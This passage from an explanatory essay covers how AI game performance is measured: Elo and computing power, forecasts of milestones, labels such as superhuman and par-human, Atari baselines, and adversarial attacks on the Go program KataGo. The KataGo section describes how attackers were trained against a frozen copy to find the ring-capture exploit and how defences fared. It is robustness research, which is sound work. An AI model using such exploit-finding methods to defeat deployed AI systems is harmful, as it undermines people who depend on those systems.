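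SSDF's list also has periods when the top program always ran on the same type of computer, so better software explains most of the gain within each. Software progress seems to have come in bursts. From 2008 to 2016, the top rating rose by 128 points, or 16 a year. From 2017 to 2020, on a newer computer, it rose by 167 points, or 56 a year, and the program that led in 2020 used a neural network to evaluate positions.

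Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* gives a higher figure for a longer period. On CCRL's list, a version of Stockfish running on one processor was rated about 950 points above Spike 1.1, the winner of CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, a gain of about 53 points a year. But Spike wasn't the strongest program of 2006, so part of the 950 points is the gap between Spike and the best programs that year.

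Another approach is to run a modern program on an old computer, or to limit it to the amount of computation that computer could do. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment from 2020 in which Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 3400 under tournament conditions. With the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, it still played at about 3000. By the author's estimate, it would have matched Kasparov on a type of home computer available in 1994. Better software could therefore have beaten him several years before Deep Blue did in 1997, without a supercomputer.

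The best program on SSDF's list in 1997 reached 2418 on a slightly slower computer. If all these ratings are on the same scale, which is doubtful, better software added about 580 points and better hardware another 400. Hardware would then account for about 41% of the total gain.

But the split changes if we count the hardware improvement first. Suppose the program from 1997 would have reached 2700 on the newer computer. Hardware would then have added 282 points, or 29% of the total, and software the other 700. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because a better program gains more from a faster computer than a worse program does. So a single percentage for hardware's share of progress means little unless the researcher explains which program ran on which computer.

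*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes choosing a fixed level of play and asking how much computing power each program needs to reach it. This measures software progress by the amount of computation it saves. However, the result depends on the chosen level. At a modest level, an old program may need only a few times as much computing power as a new one, but at a rating of 3400 it might need more than anyone could provide.

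### Computing power and Elo

In many games, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of Elo points. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern for the computing power used to train programs in the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found a similar relationship among historical chess and Go programs, only some of which used machine learning. Historical comparisons like this can overstate the effect of computing power, because later programs usually also had better algorithms.

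The straight line can be written as

R = a + b × log₁₀ C

where C is computing power and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. Since the Bradley–Terry strength π equals 10^(R/400), this gives

π = 10^(a/400) × C^(b/400)

Strength is therefore proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, a relationship called a power law. For example, if a tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5. A program given a hundred times the computing power then becomes ten times as strong, so it has odds of ten to one against its earlier version.

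The formula also implies that adding another 200 Elo points always takes ten times the computing power the program already uses. If computing power doubles every two years, Elo rises by about 30 points a year even if nobody improves the software. We would therefore expect exponentially growing inputs to produce a straight line on SSDF's chart.

Fogelson and colleagues use the difference between strength and win rates to ask whether developers with small budgets can catch up. Suppose programs A and B both start at the world champion's rating and gain 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in computing power. A gets a tenfold increase every five years and B every ten years.

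| Years | A's lead over B | A's score against the champion | B's score against the champion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 400 points | 91% for a 400-point lead, 99% for A's 800 | 91% |
| 40 | 800 points | 99.99% | 99% |

After 20 years, A is rated 800 points above the champion and scores 99% against them, while B is 400 points above and scores 91%. Over the next 20 years, A's lead over B doubles to 800 points, but the difference between their scores against the champion shrinks from eight percentage points to one. Eventually, either program will be good enough for someone who only wants to beat the champion, but winning a tournament between programs will still require A.

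The power law can't continue forever in every game. In draughts, for example, no amount of computing power can produce a program that beats a perfect opponent. Fogelson and colleagues also cite experiments in which Elo eventually levelled off as programs got more computing power during the game.

### Forecasts of game milestones

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. If programs of the time played at a rating of about 800 and a champion at about 2700, the prediction required a gain of 190 points a year. The dates and ratings that AI Impacts uses imply an average gain of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. Simon and Newell had no series of program ratings to extend, so they couldn't have made this comparison.

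By the 1990s, forecasters had a trend they could extend. The top rating on SSDF's list rose 675 points between the end of 1984 and the end of 1995, or about 61 a year. Continuing that line from 2306 to Kasparov's later peak of 2851 gives a date in late 2004, less than two years before Rybka passed that peak. The same calculation from the end of 1990 gives 1999, about seven years too early, because progress had been unusually fast in the late 1980s. Both forecasts benefit from hindsight, since they use Kasparov's later peak and ratings that seem to include the cut SSDF made in 2000.

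Even the better forecast would have missed Deep Blue, because SSDF's list didn't include purpose-built supercomputers. Forecasters can use a trend to estimate when ordinary programs will reach a given level, but it may not help them predict when someone will spend enough to get there sooner.

AlphaGo's victory at Go surprised some experts, but they would not have forecast it any better by extending the recent trend, because progress had stalled for years beforehand.

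In a 2016 survey, AI experts' median forecast for StarCraft was six years, or 2022. AlphaStar beat a strong professional after about two years, but the version that played on the public ladder in 2019 was below the best players. The forecast therefore looks too late if the milestone is beating a professional, but AlphaStar's results don't show that it was too late for beating the best players. A median forecast also means the milestone is about as likely to come before that date as after it, so a single outcome is little evidence of whether the experts' probabilities were reasonable.

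These are only a few forecasts, and people remember some of them because they were so wrong, so they can't show how accurate AI forecasts usually are. But they suggest that a long rating series is a better starting point for a forecast than intuition, as long as the methods and spending behind it don't change suddenly.

### From rating points to other tasks

Rating points measure the odds of winning, which can matter much more to some people than to others. A program that improves from 1500 to 1600 could give a club player a more challenging opponent. An improvement from 3500 to 3600 makes no practical difference to that player, who would lose to the program at either rating, but it could decide a tournament between engines.

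Fogelson and colleagues describe a similar difference between two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants fewer errors in each piece, so the benefit of a better AI stops growing as its success rate approaches 100%. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks, and the benefit of that has no such limit. The same improvement in the AI could help one engineer a little and the other a lot, and Elo ratings cannot show this difference.

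The pace of progress in games doesn't carry over to other tasks either. AI Impacts (2020) reports that in image classification, programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that at the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players in two or three years. That covers only the top part of the human range, so it isn't directly comparable with the decades AI took in chess.

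AI Impacts uses these cases to examine the claim that AI will pass quickly from the level of an ordinary person to genius level. Supporters of the claim argue that human brains are nearly identical compared with all the minds that could exist, so crossing the human range should take little engineering effort. Programs took decades to get from beginner to champion, which counts against the claim, at least for board games. But supporters can reply that board games are an exception, and most of AI Impacts' well-documented cases are board games.

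The similarity of human brains is weak evidence too. AI Impacts compares differences between people to faults in a machine. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but we can't tell from this how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. People could therefore differ greatly in skill whether or not it is easy to build an AI that crosses the range between them.

Years are also a poor unit for comparing periods with different rates of investment. Suppose again that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 Elo points and that the software stays the same. Going from 800 to 2800 then requires ten tenfold increases. This takes about 66 years if computing power doubles every two years, but only ten years if it grows tenfold every year.

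## What do "optimal", "superhuman", "high-human", "par-human" and "sub-human" mean?

Anyone who dates an AI milestone has to decide what counts as reaching it. One common scale sorts game results into five classes:

- **Optimal:** it is impossible to do better.
- **Superhuman:** better than all humans.
- **High-human:** better than most humans.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most humans.
- **Sub-human:** worse than most humans.

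These classes work even for games without ratings, but their boundaries are vague. "About as good as most" is the hardest to apply. Suppose the ratings in a chess club follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, and two players count as similar if their ratings are within 100 points. A program in the middle of the club is then similar to only 26% of the members. For it to be similar to half of them, we would have to allow a gap of about 200 points, at which the stronger player scores 76%.

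"High-human" is the widest of the middle classes. By Plaat's figures, a mid-level chess player is rated about 1600, so the class runs from there almost to Carlsen's 2837. A program could improve for decades and still be classed as high-human.

### Where the classes come from

It is unclear who devised the scale. *Evaluating progress*, an anonymous blog post from January 2010, has only four classes and uses "super-human" to mean better than most humans and "strong super-human" to mean better than all humans. Rajani (2011), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same four classes without giving a source. The surrounding sentences are nearly identical to those in the post, so either Rajani copied the post or both copied an older text.

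Later versions divide the scale differently. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an AI Alignment Forum entry last updated in June 2016, splits "superhuman" in two. A strongly superhuman program is better than all humans by a significant margin, while a weakly superhuman one beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. The page *relative ability* on the forum LessWrong has its own longer scale but also mentions the five classes above, which it credits to "the other Wiki", a joking name for Wikipedia.

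The same program can get different labels under different definitions. A program that beats 90% of players was "super-human" by the 2010 definition and is "high-human" by the current one. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* uses "subhuman" for anything weaker than a top human, so the program would be "subhuman" by that definition.

### Optimal play and solved games

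"Optimal" means that a program plays the game perfectly, while the other four labels compare the program with people. In tic-tac-toe, people can learn perfect play with a little practice, so a perfect program is optimal without being superhuman. In chess, programs are far better than any human, but nobody has shown that they play perfectly.

To prove that a program is optimal, researchers have to solve the game, at least in part. There are three degrees of solution:

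- **Ultra-weakly solved:** there is a proof of the result from the starting position if both sides play perfectly, but not necessarily a method for achieving it.
- **Weakly solved:** there is also a method that secures this result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does.
- **Strongly solved:** there is a method for playing perfectly from every legal position, including those that arise only after mistakes.

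The board game Hex shows that it's possible to know which player can always win without knowing how. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must be the one who can always win. This argument works on a board of any size, but the first player can't use it to find the winning moves.

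James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Lecture slides by Sturtevant, in *When will human intelligence be surpassed?*, describe the team's database, which gives the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. The team then searched forward from the start of the game until enough lines of play reached the database to prove the draw. The database covers fewer than one in a million of all checkers positions, so this is far from a strong solution.

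Sturtevant also mentions that the team had to overcome "the stigma" of checkers supposedly having been solved in 1963, long before there was any proof. Experts could also be wrong about single positions. Human analysts had a century to study one position and judged it a win for White, but the program Chinook found in its database that it was a draw.

According to a definition quoted by AI Impacts, a weak solution doesn't guarantee good results against opponents who make mistakes. For example, a checkers program that never loses but doesn't play to win might draw every game in a tournament of amateurs, while a program that sometimes errs but sets traps scores 80%. The second program would have the higher rating, although only the first is optimal in the sense of a weak solution.

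### Poker and the lifetime test

A perfect poker player still loses many hands through bad luck, so researchers define "solved" in poker by exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. A strategy with zero exploitability can't lose in the long run if the players take turns in each seat.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, the form of the game with fixed bet sizes. By their calculation, the best possible opponent would win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against their program, Cepheus, or about one cent per hand with a big blind of $10.

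They justified "essentially solved" by asking whether anyone could notice this flaw in a lifetime of play:

1. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off plays about 61 million hands.
2. Luck gives the result of one hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Averaged over 61 million hands, this falls to 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064 big blinds.
3. To show with 95% confidence that the player has a real advantage, the average win has to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.00105 big blinds per hand.
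4. The best possible opponent expects to win 0.00099, slightly less than that.

The result depends heavily on the chosen threshold. The perfect opponent would still finish ahead in about 94% of such lifetimes, and we would expect its advantage to be detectable if the threshold were 90% confidence or 100 years of play. The Jordan Times quotes the poker researcher Tuomas Sandholm as saying that the game "has almost been solved", which seems the better description. But the bound is still very strong evidence, because it covers every possible opponent and not just those who take part in a match.

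### How high can a chess rating go?

Chess is much too large to solve by the method used for checkers, but one way to judge how close a program is to perfect play is to test whether a person's advice can improve its moves. The LessWrong page calls a program "efficient" when advice no longer helps, and dates this point in chess to around 2016, when teams of people and computers began to do worse than computers playing alone. It dates superhuman chess to ten years earlier, so people could still improve the programs' play long after they could no longer beat the programs.

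In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *Elo and "Objective" Metrics* (2025), Regan argues that chess ratings have an upper limit. He calls a player "top-class" if they can expect at least 25% of the points against any opponent, for example by drawing half the games and losing the rest. He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 is top-class on ordinary hardware, with two hours per game and 30 extra seconds per move. In the Elo formula, a score of 25% corresponds to a deficit of 191 points. If Regan is right, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish, which puts the limit in the 3800s.

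Stockfish would have to vary its moves a little for this to work, because an opponent who knew exactly how it would reply could prepare a game that leads to one of its mistakes. Nobody has proved that even a randomised Stockfish would score 25% against a perfect player, since no perfect player is available to test it.

The limit also depends on the rating list. Adding 191 points to Stockfish's April 2026 rating of 3652 on CCRL's list gives 3843, but adding them to Stockfish 19's rating of 3905 on Pohl's list gives 4096. The gap of about 200 points matters more to the argument than either total. If the gap is right, the best programs are much further ahead of people than they are behind a perfect player.

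Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from the quality of people's moves. He plotted ratings against how often players chose the engine's top move and extended the line to 100%, which gave a rating above 5000. He then plotted ratings against players' average error and extended the line to zero. For games from the second half of 2024, this gave 3193, which can't be right because it is below Stockfish's own rating.

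He has a good explanation for the failure. Strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so a perfect player wouldn't match any one of them every time. And the engine settings he used to judge the moves give a playing level of only about 3100 to 3200, too weak to grade a perfect player.

People may be even worse at judging how far they are from perfect play. The LessWrong page quotes a remark from the Go world that players had thought they were one or two stones below God, but after playing AlphaGo thought it was more like three or four. Stones are the head start a weaker player receives in a handicap game.

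### Better than which people?

The labels "superhuman", "high-human", "par-human" and "sub-human" mean little unless the writer specifies which humans are the comparison group. Suppose a chess program has a rating of 1600. The following table uses Plaat's rough landmarks to compare it with a typical member of three populations.

| Population | Typical rating | Program's expected score | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
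| All people | 800 or less | at least 99% | High-human |
| Regular players | 1600 | 50% | Par-human |
| Professionals | 2400 | 1% | Sub-human |

The boundaries between these populations are uncertain too. "Regular players" could mean people who play online every week or people with a FIDE rating. FIDE's list starts at 1400, so it leaves out many weak players. In early 2024, 85% of the players on it were rated below 2000. A program rated 2000 would therefore be high-human among FIDE-rated players, but its expected score against a professional rated 2400 would be only 9%.

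The meaning of "superhuman" depends less on the choice of population. A program that is better than every professional is normally better than everyone else too, because the best player belongs to all three populations.

One advantage of labels based on rank over ratings is that they can stay the same when the rating scale changes. FIDE's adjustment in March 2024 changed most players' ratings but not their order, so a program that was better than 60% of them before the adjustment was still better than 60% afterwards.

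The LessWrong page avoids the problem of populations by comparing a program with one kind of person at a time. It describes chess on a home computer in 1991 as par-human relative to a strong amateur, because each would win some games. For 1986, it compares the computer with a human master and describes the computer as clearly weaker but able to produce surprising moves. Because the two entries compare computers with different people, they don't show how much computers improved in those five years.

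The five classes also have no place for a program that is level with the world champion. Four years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Schaeffer (2001) wrote in *A Gamut of Games* that programs had surpassed the best humans in checkers, Othello and Scrabble, but were only comparable to the world champion in chess and backgammon. On this scale, the chess program would have to be either "superhuman", which six games against Kasparov couldn't establish, or "high-human", along with programs that a good club player could beat.

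### The Atari scores

Researchers had a long dispute over which human scores to use as the reference point for Atari games. They have used about 60 games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, to test programs that learn by trial and error. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that played many of these games. They compared it with a professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and then played episodes of up to five minutes.

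Researchers turned this into a standard score:

score = 100% × (program − random) / (human − random)

Here "program" and "human" are the points each earned, and "random" is the points a program earns by pressing buttons at random. A result above 100% means the program outscored the human tester, and many papers treated this as superhuman.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the best human scores on record. They call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, which is fair for someone with two hours of practice, whatever their profession. In Space Invaders, the difference looks like this:

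| Player | Points |
|---|---:|
| Random play | 136 |
| Professional tester | 1,669 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues' program | 7,385 |
| Human record | 621,535 |

The program scores 473% on the usual scale, where 100% is the human level. If 100% is the record instead, it scores about 1.2%.

The median record across the games is about 4,400% on the usual scale. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of about 200%. Toromanoff and colleagues combined Rainbow with another method. In the median game, their improved version got only about 3% of the way from random play to the record, and it beat the record in four of 58 games.

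The reported average for the records is 99,300% on the usual scale, but this figure is misleading because Video Pinball alone accounts for more than three-quarters of it. In that game, the tester scored fewer than 2,000 points more than random play, while the record is over 89 million, which gives about 4.6 million percent. The median is a much better guide.

World records are a strict standard, though. A record is the best game anyone has submitted, possibly after thousands of attempts, whereas the program's score is an average over 100 games. The record-holder's own average might also be far below the record. Time limits matter too, because people set many of the records in sessions of several hours. The improved program beat no records when games were limited to five minutes, one when they were limited to 30 minutes, and four when there was practically no limit. In three games it was still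 scoring after 100 hours, which suggests that some of its success against the records came from not getting tired.

The tester's scores are also poor evidence for the weaker labels, because nobody knows whether the tester was better or worse than most people with the same practice. To call a program high-human or par-human, researchers would have needed a sample of players to estimate what share of people it would beat.

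The dispute continued after 2019. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), a team led by Badia claimed superhuman performance in 2020 because its program beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. The review argues that such programs were still far from superhuman and collects human records for all 57 games. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposes counting the games in which a program equals or beats the human record. One huge score can't inflate this count, but the count is the same whether the program misses a record by 1% or 99%.

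### Percentiles instead of names

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the vague "most humans" with percentiles in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. The framework rates a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it covers, so a chess program can have a high level while remaining "narrow". A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the levels of performance:

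| Level | Standard | Nearest of the five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Depends on the population |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Par-human or high-human |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | High-human |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | High-human |
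| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Superhuman |

The revised version of September 2025 changes the name of Level 4 to "Exceptional", as its listing explains, which doesn't affect the percentiles.

The levels divide the overly broad "high-human" class, but "skilled adults" still needs a definition. Our program rated 1600 is at about Level 2 if skilled chess players are those who play regularly, but no higher than Level 1 if they are professionals.

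Level 4 also covers a wide range of skill at the top. Among FIDE's nearly 300,000 active players, the 99th percentile is around 3,000th place, so a program could reach Level 4 and still lose to nearly all of the roughly 1,800 grandmasters. The original table, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it, puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, although both won matches against world-class champions. AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players, would belong there too.

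Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Each system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms when they are given the same tasks, instructions and tools. These people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a similar standard, "a well-educated adult".

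These groups suit tests of general ability but are a poor basis for claims about superhuman play. About half a million people, or roughly one in 16,000 worldwide, have a standard FIDE rating. A random sample of 1,000 people would have a 94% chance of including none of them. Even if rated players were five times as common among educated adults, the chance of including none would still be 73%. A program could therefore beat everyone in the sample at chess and still lose to an ordinary tournament player.

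Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In a competitive game, researchers can find the maximum more directly, because they can use the rating list to decide whom to invite.

### What evidence does each label need?

The evidence required depends on which claim a label makes:

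| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Optimal | A proof or, in a game of chance, a calculated limit on losses to any opponent |
| Superhuman | Enough games against the best players, with the rules, time limits and program version stated |
| High-human | A percentile in a named population |
| Par-human | A percentile, and a stated range around the middle that counts as similar |
| Sub-human | Results against typical members of a named population, who had comparable instructions and practice |

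Beating the top player is not always enough to call a program "superhuman", because a short match leaves a wide margin of error. Opponents also need time to look for weaknesses, since some Go programs that were stronger than any human in normal play have lost to people who found a weakness to exploit.

A reply to the forum post on superhuman performance suggests reporting two results: the highest-ranked person whom the program beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats the program more than 60% of the time. For a program without strange weaknesses, the two people should have similar ranks. If the program can compete with the world champion but regularly loses to someone ranked 5,000th, a single label would hide this weakness. The 40% and 60% thresholds are arbitrary, as the reply notes, and finding the second person requires games against many opponents.

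Published lists of milestones often lack this evidence or go out of date. In 2010, *Evaluating progress* still described chess programs as only "nearing" being better than all humans, although the top rating on SSDF's list had been hundreds of points above Kasparov's best since 2008. In August 2011, an editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Progress in artificial intelligence* removed the citation for the claim that computers were par-human at Go, because it cited Wikipedia itself. He thought the claim was clearly true but couldn't quickly find another source. Go programs at the time played at roughly strong amateur level, so "par-human" was plausible compared with serious players but far too low compared with people in general.

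Stratego is a more recent case. One public list that uses the five classes still labels it "high-human", with the date 2022. That label was reasonable for DeepNash, DeepMind's program of that year, but Ataraxos clearly beat a four-time world champion in 2025. Anyone using the list to count the games in which AI has passed the best humans would miss Stratego.

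## Can a system rated above every human still be beaten?

A rating averages a player's results over the opponents that player has met. Suppose program A has a 99% chance of winning against each of 1,000 equally rated opponents, while program B always beats 990 of them and always loses to the other ten. Both score 99%, so both are rated about 800 points above their opponents. OpenAI Five's record against the public, which included ten straight losses to one team, looked a little like B's.

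A rating measures a program's average-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets. It doesn't measure worst-case strength, which is how well the program does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Go provides the best evidence of how much the two can differ.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, and many professionals practise with it. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned mainly by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to search ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

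Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs purely to beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022. With 4,096 visits, they estimate, this network was already much stronger than the best human players. They could run it on any position but had no access to its internal weights. The training worked like this:

1. The attacker started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
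2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the team switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It exploited a scoring loophole: KataGo passed too early and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo then got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, even hopeless ones. After the team added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

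Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against this patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works without the patch:

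| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Extra search helps KataGo, but the gain is small for the amount of search added. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while the attacker used only 600 visits. The last figure comes from only fifty games, so the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still above half. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

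The attacker had never played the Go programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo before, but it won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against them. Although low for an attack, these win rates are very high for a bad Go player. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several more top programs.

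The attacker that beats KataGo plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. This pattern is called intransitivity. Wang and colleagues were looking for it, because a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each player has a single strength, so it cannot represent a loop in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo means odds of 36 to 1, or a lead of about 620 Elo points. If an amateur wins nine in ten games against the attacker, the odds are 9 to 1. Under the model, the two odds multiply, making the amateur a 324-to-1 favourite over KataGo, but in reality the amateur would almost never win.

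### Three defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

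*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, as well as two others. The last column shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each system at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Effect on known attacks | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | The original attacker no longer won | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The final version beat all earlier attackers | 42% |
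| A different kind of neural network | The original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits | 78% |

The first row refers to KataGo's version of May 2024. By then, Wu had added more ring positions to the training, including some from the team's newest attackers. The team also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, involving Go's superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to take one back, but the rule forbids it. This attacker was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

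For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against. To check whether this protected it against unfamiliar attacks, the team trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the defended program's compute, this attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection, but not against the last attacker in the series, which still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

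The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so the team trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals but still lost to adversarial attacks, which shows that convolution isn't the whole explanation. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, so these defeats aren't evidence that a program clearly above every human can be beaten. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes both designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

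A KataGo developer gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. Rings can differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in what is inside them and in how many moves it takes to capture each group. Fights between large groups in ordinary Go also vary enormously, but plenty of them come up when KataGo plays itself. Rings rarely do, and KataGo doesn't seem to handle them using what it has learned about other groups. An attacker needs to find only one or two of the many remaining flaws, so it has no reason to look for more.

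This would explain why known attacks are easy to stop but new ones keep appearing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had "one or two bugs" or many errors that would keep producing new exploits. The results favour the second possibility, although a much larger collection of attacks might eventually cover all the errors.

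It's hard to tell from these win rates how quickly KataGo was becoming more robust. According to FAR.AI, at 65,536 visits, the best ring attacker against the December 2023 version won 27% of its games, and the best against the May 2024 version won 56%. The two attackers were trained differently, so the higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean KataGo had become easier to beat.

### The position in 2026

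The ring attack is still the standard example of a severe weakness in a strong program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, cites the attack's win rate of over 97%. But that figure is for KataGo's 2022 network, and the program has changed a lot since then. The tests by Tseng and colleagues seem to be the latest thorough ones, so it is unclear how well a new attacker would do against the current version.

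In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Before the match, some analysts thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had studied KataGo for months. Press accounts describe careful territorial play and one large fight in the centre, and do not mention a ring attack.

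Three games can't establish that two stones make the contest even. If KataGo won 80% of such games, Shin would still win at least two of three about 10% of the time. He said he wasn't confident of beating it consistently with this handicap. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* also quotes him as saying that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. Pelrine used a trick to win even games and games with the handicap in the bot's favour. Shin's view fits these attack results if he meant ordinary play.

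### Why Elo can't describe a loop

The simplest loop is rock–paper–scissors. Suppose three programs each always play the same one of the three moves, and every pair plays equally often:

| Pairing | Actual result | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Paper against rock | Paper always wins | 50% each |
| Rock against scissors | Rock always wins | 50% each |
| Scissors against paper | Scissors always wins | 50% each |

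Each program wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts that every pairing will be even. More games wouldn't help, because the ratings already match each program's total score.

The same thing would happen to the Go players. Suppose KataGo, the attacker and an amateur play a round robin, with KataGo always beating the amateur and the amateur again winning nine in ten games against the attacker. They would average 1.03, 1.07 and 0.90 points over their two games. Their Elo ratings would all be within about 40 points of each other, which would predict that the amateur scores 46% against KataGo. In a normal rating pool, hardly anyone uses the attack, so KataGo's rating stays high and doesn't reflect the weakness.

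Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split a table of results into an ordered part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose A's win rate against B corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points, B's win rate against C also corresponds to a lead of 200, but A's win rate against C corresponds to a lead of only 100. If ratings fully explained these results, A would lead C by 400.

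1. Average each player's leads over all three players, counting a lead of zero over themselves. This gives A a rating of 100, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −100.
2. Calculate the leads these ratings predict: 100 for A over B, 100 for B over C, and 200 for A over C.
3. Subtract them from the actual leads. A does 100 points better than predicted against B, B does 100 better against C, and C does 100 better against A.

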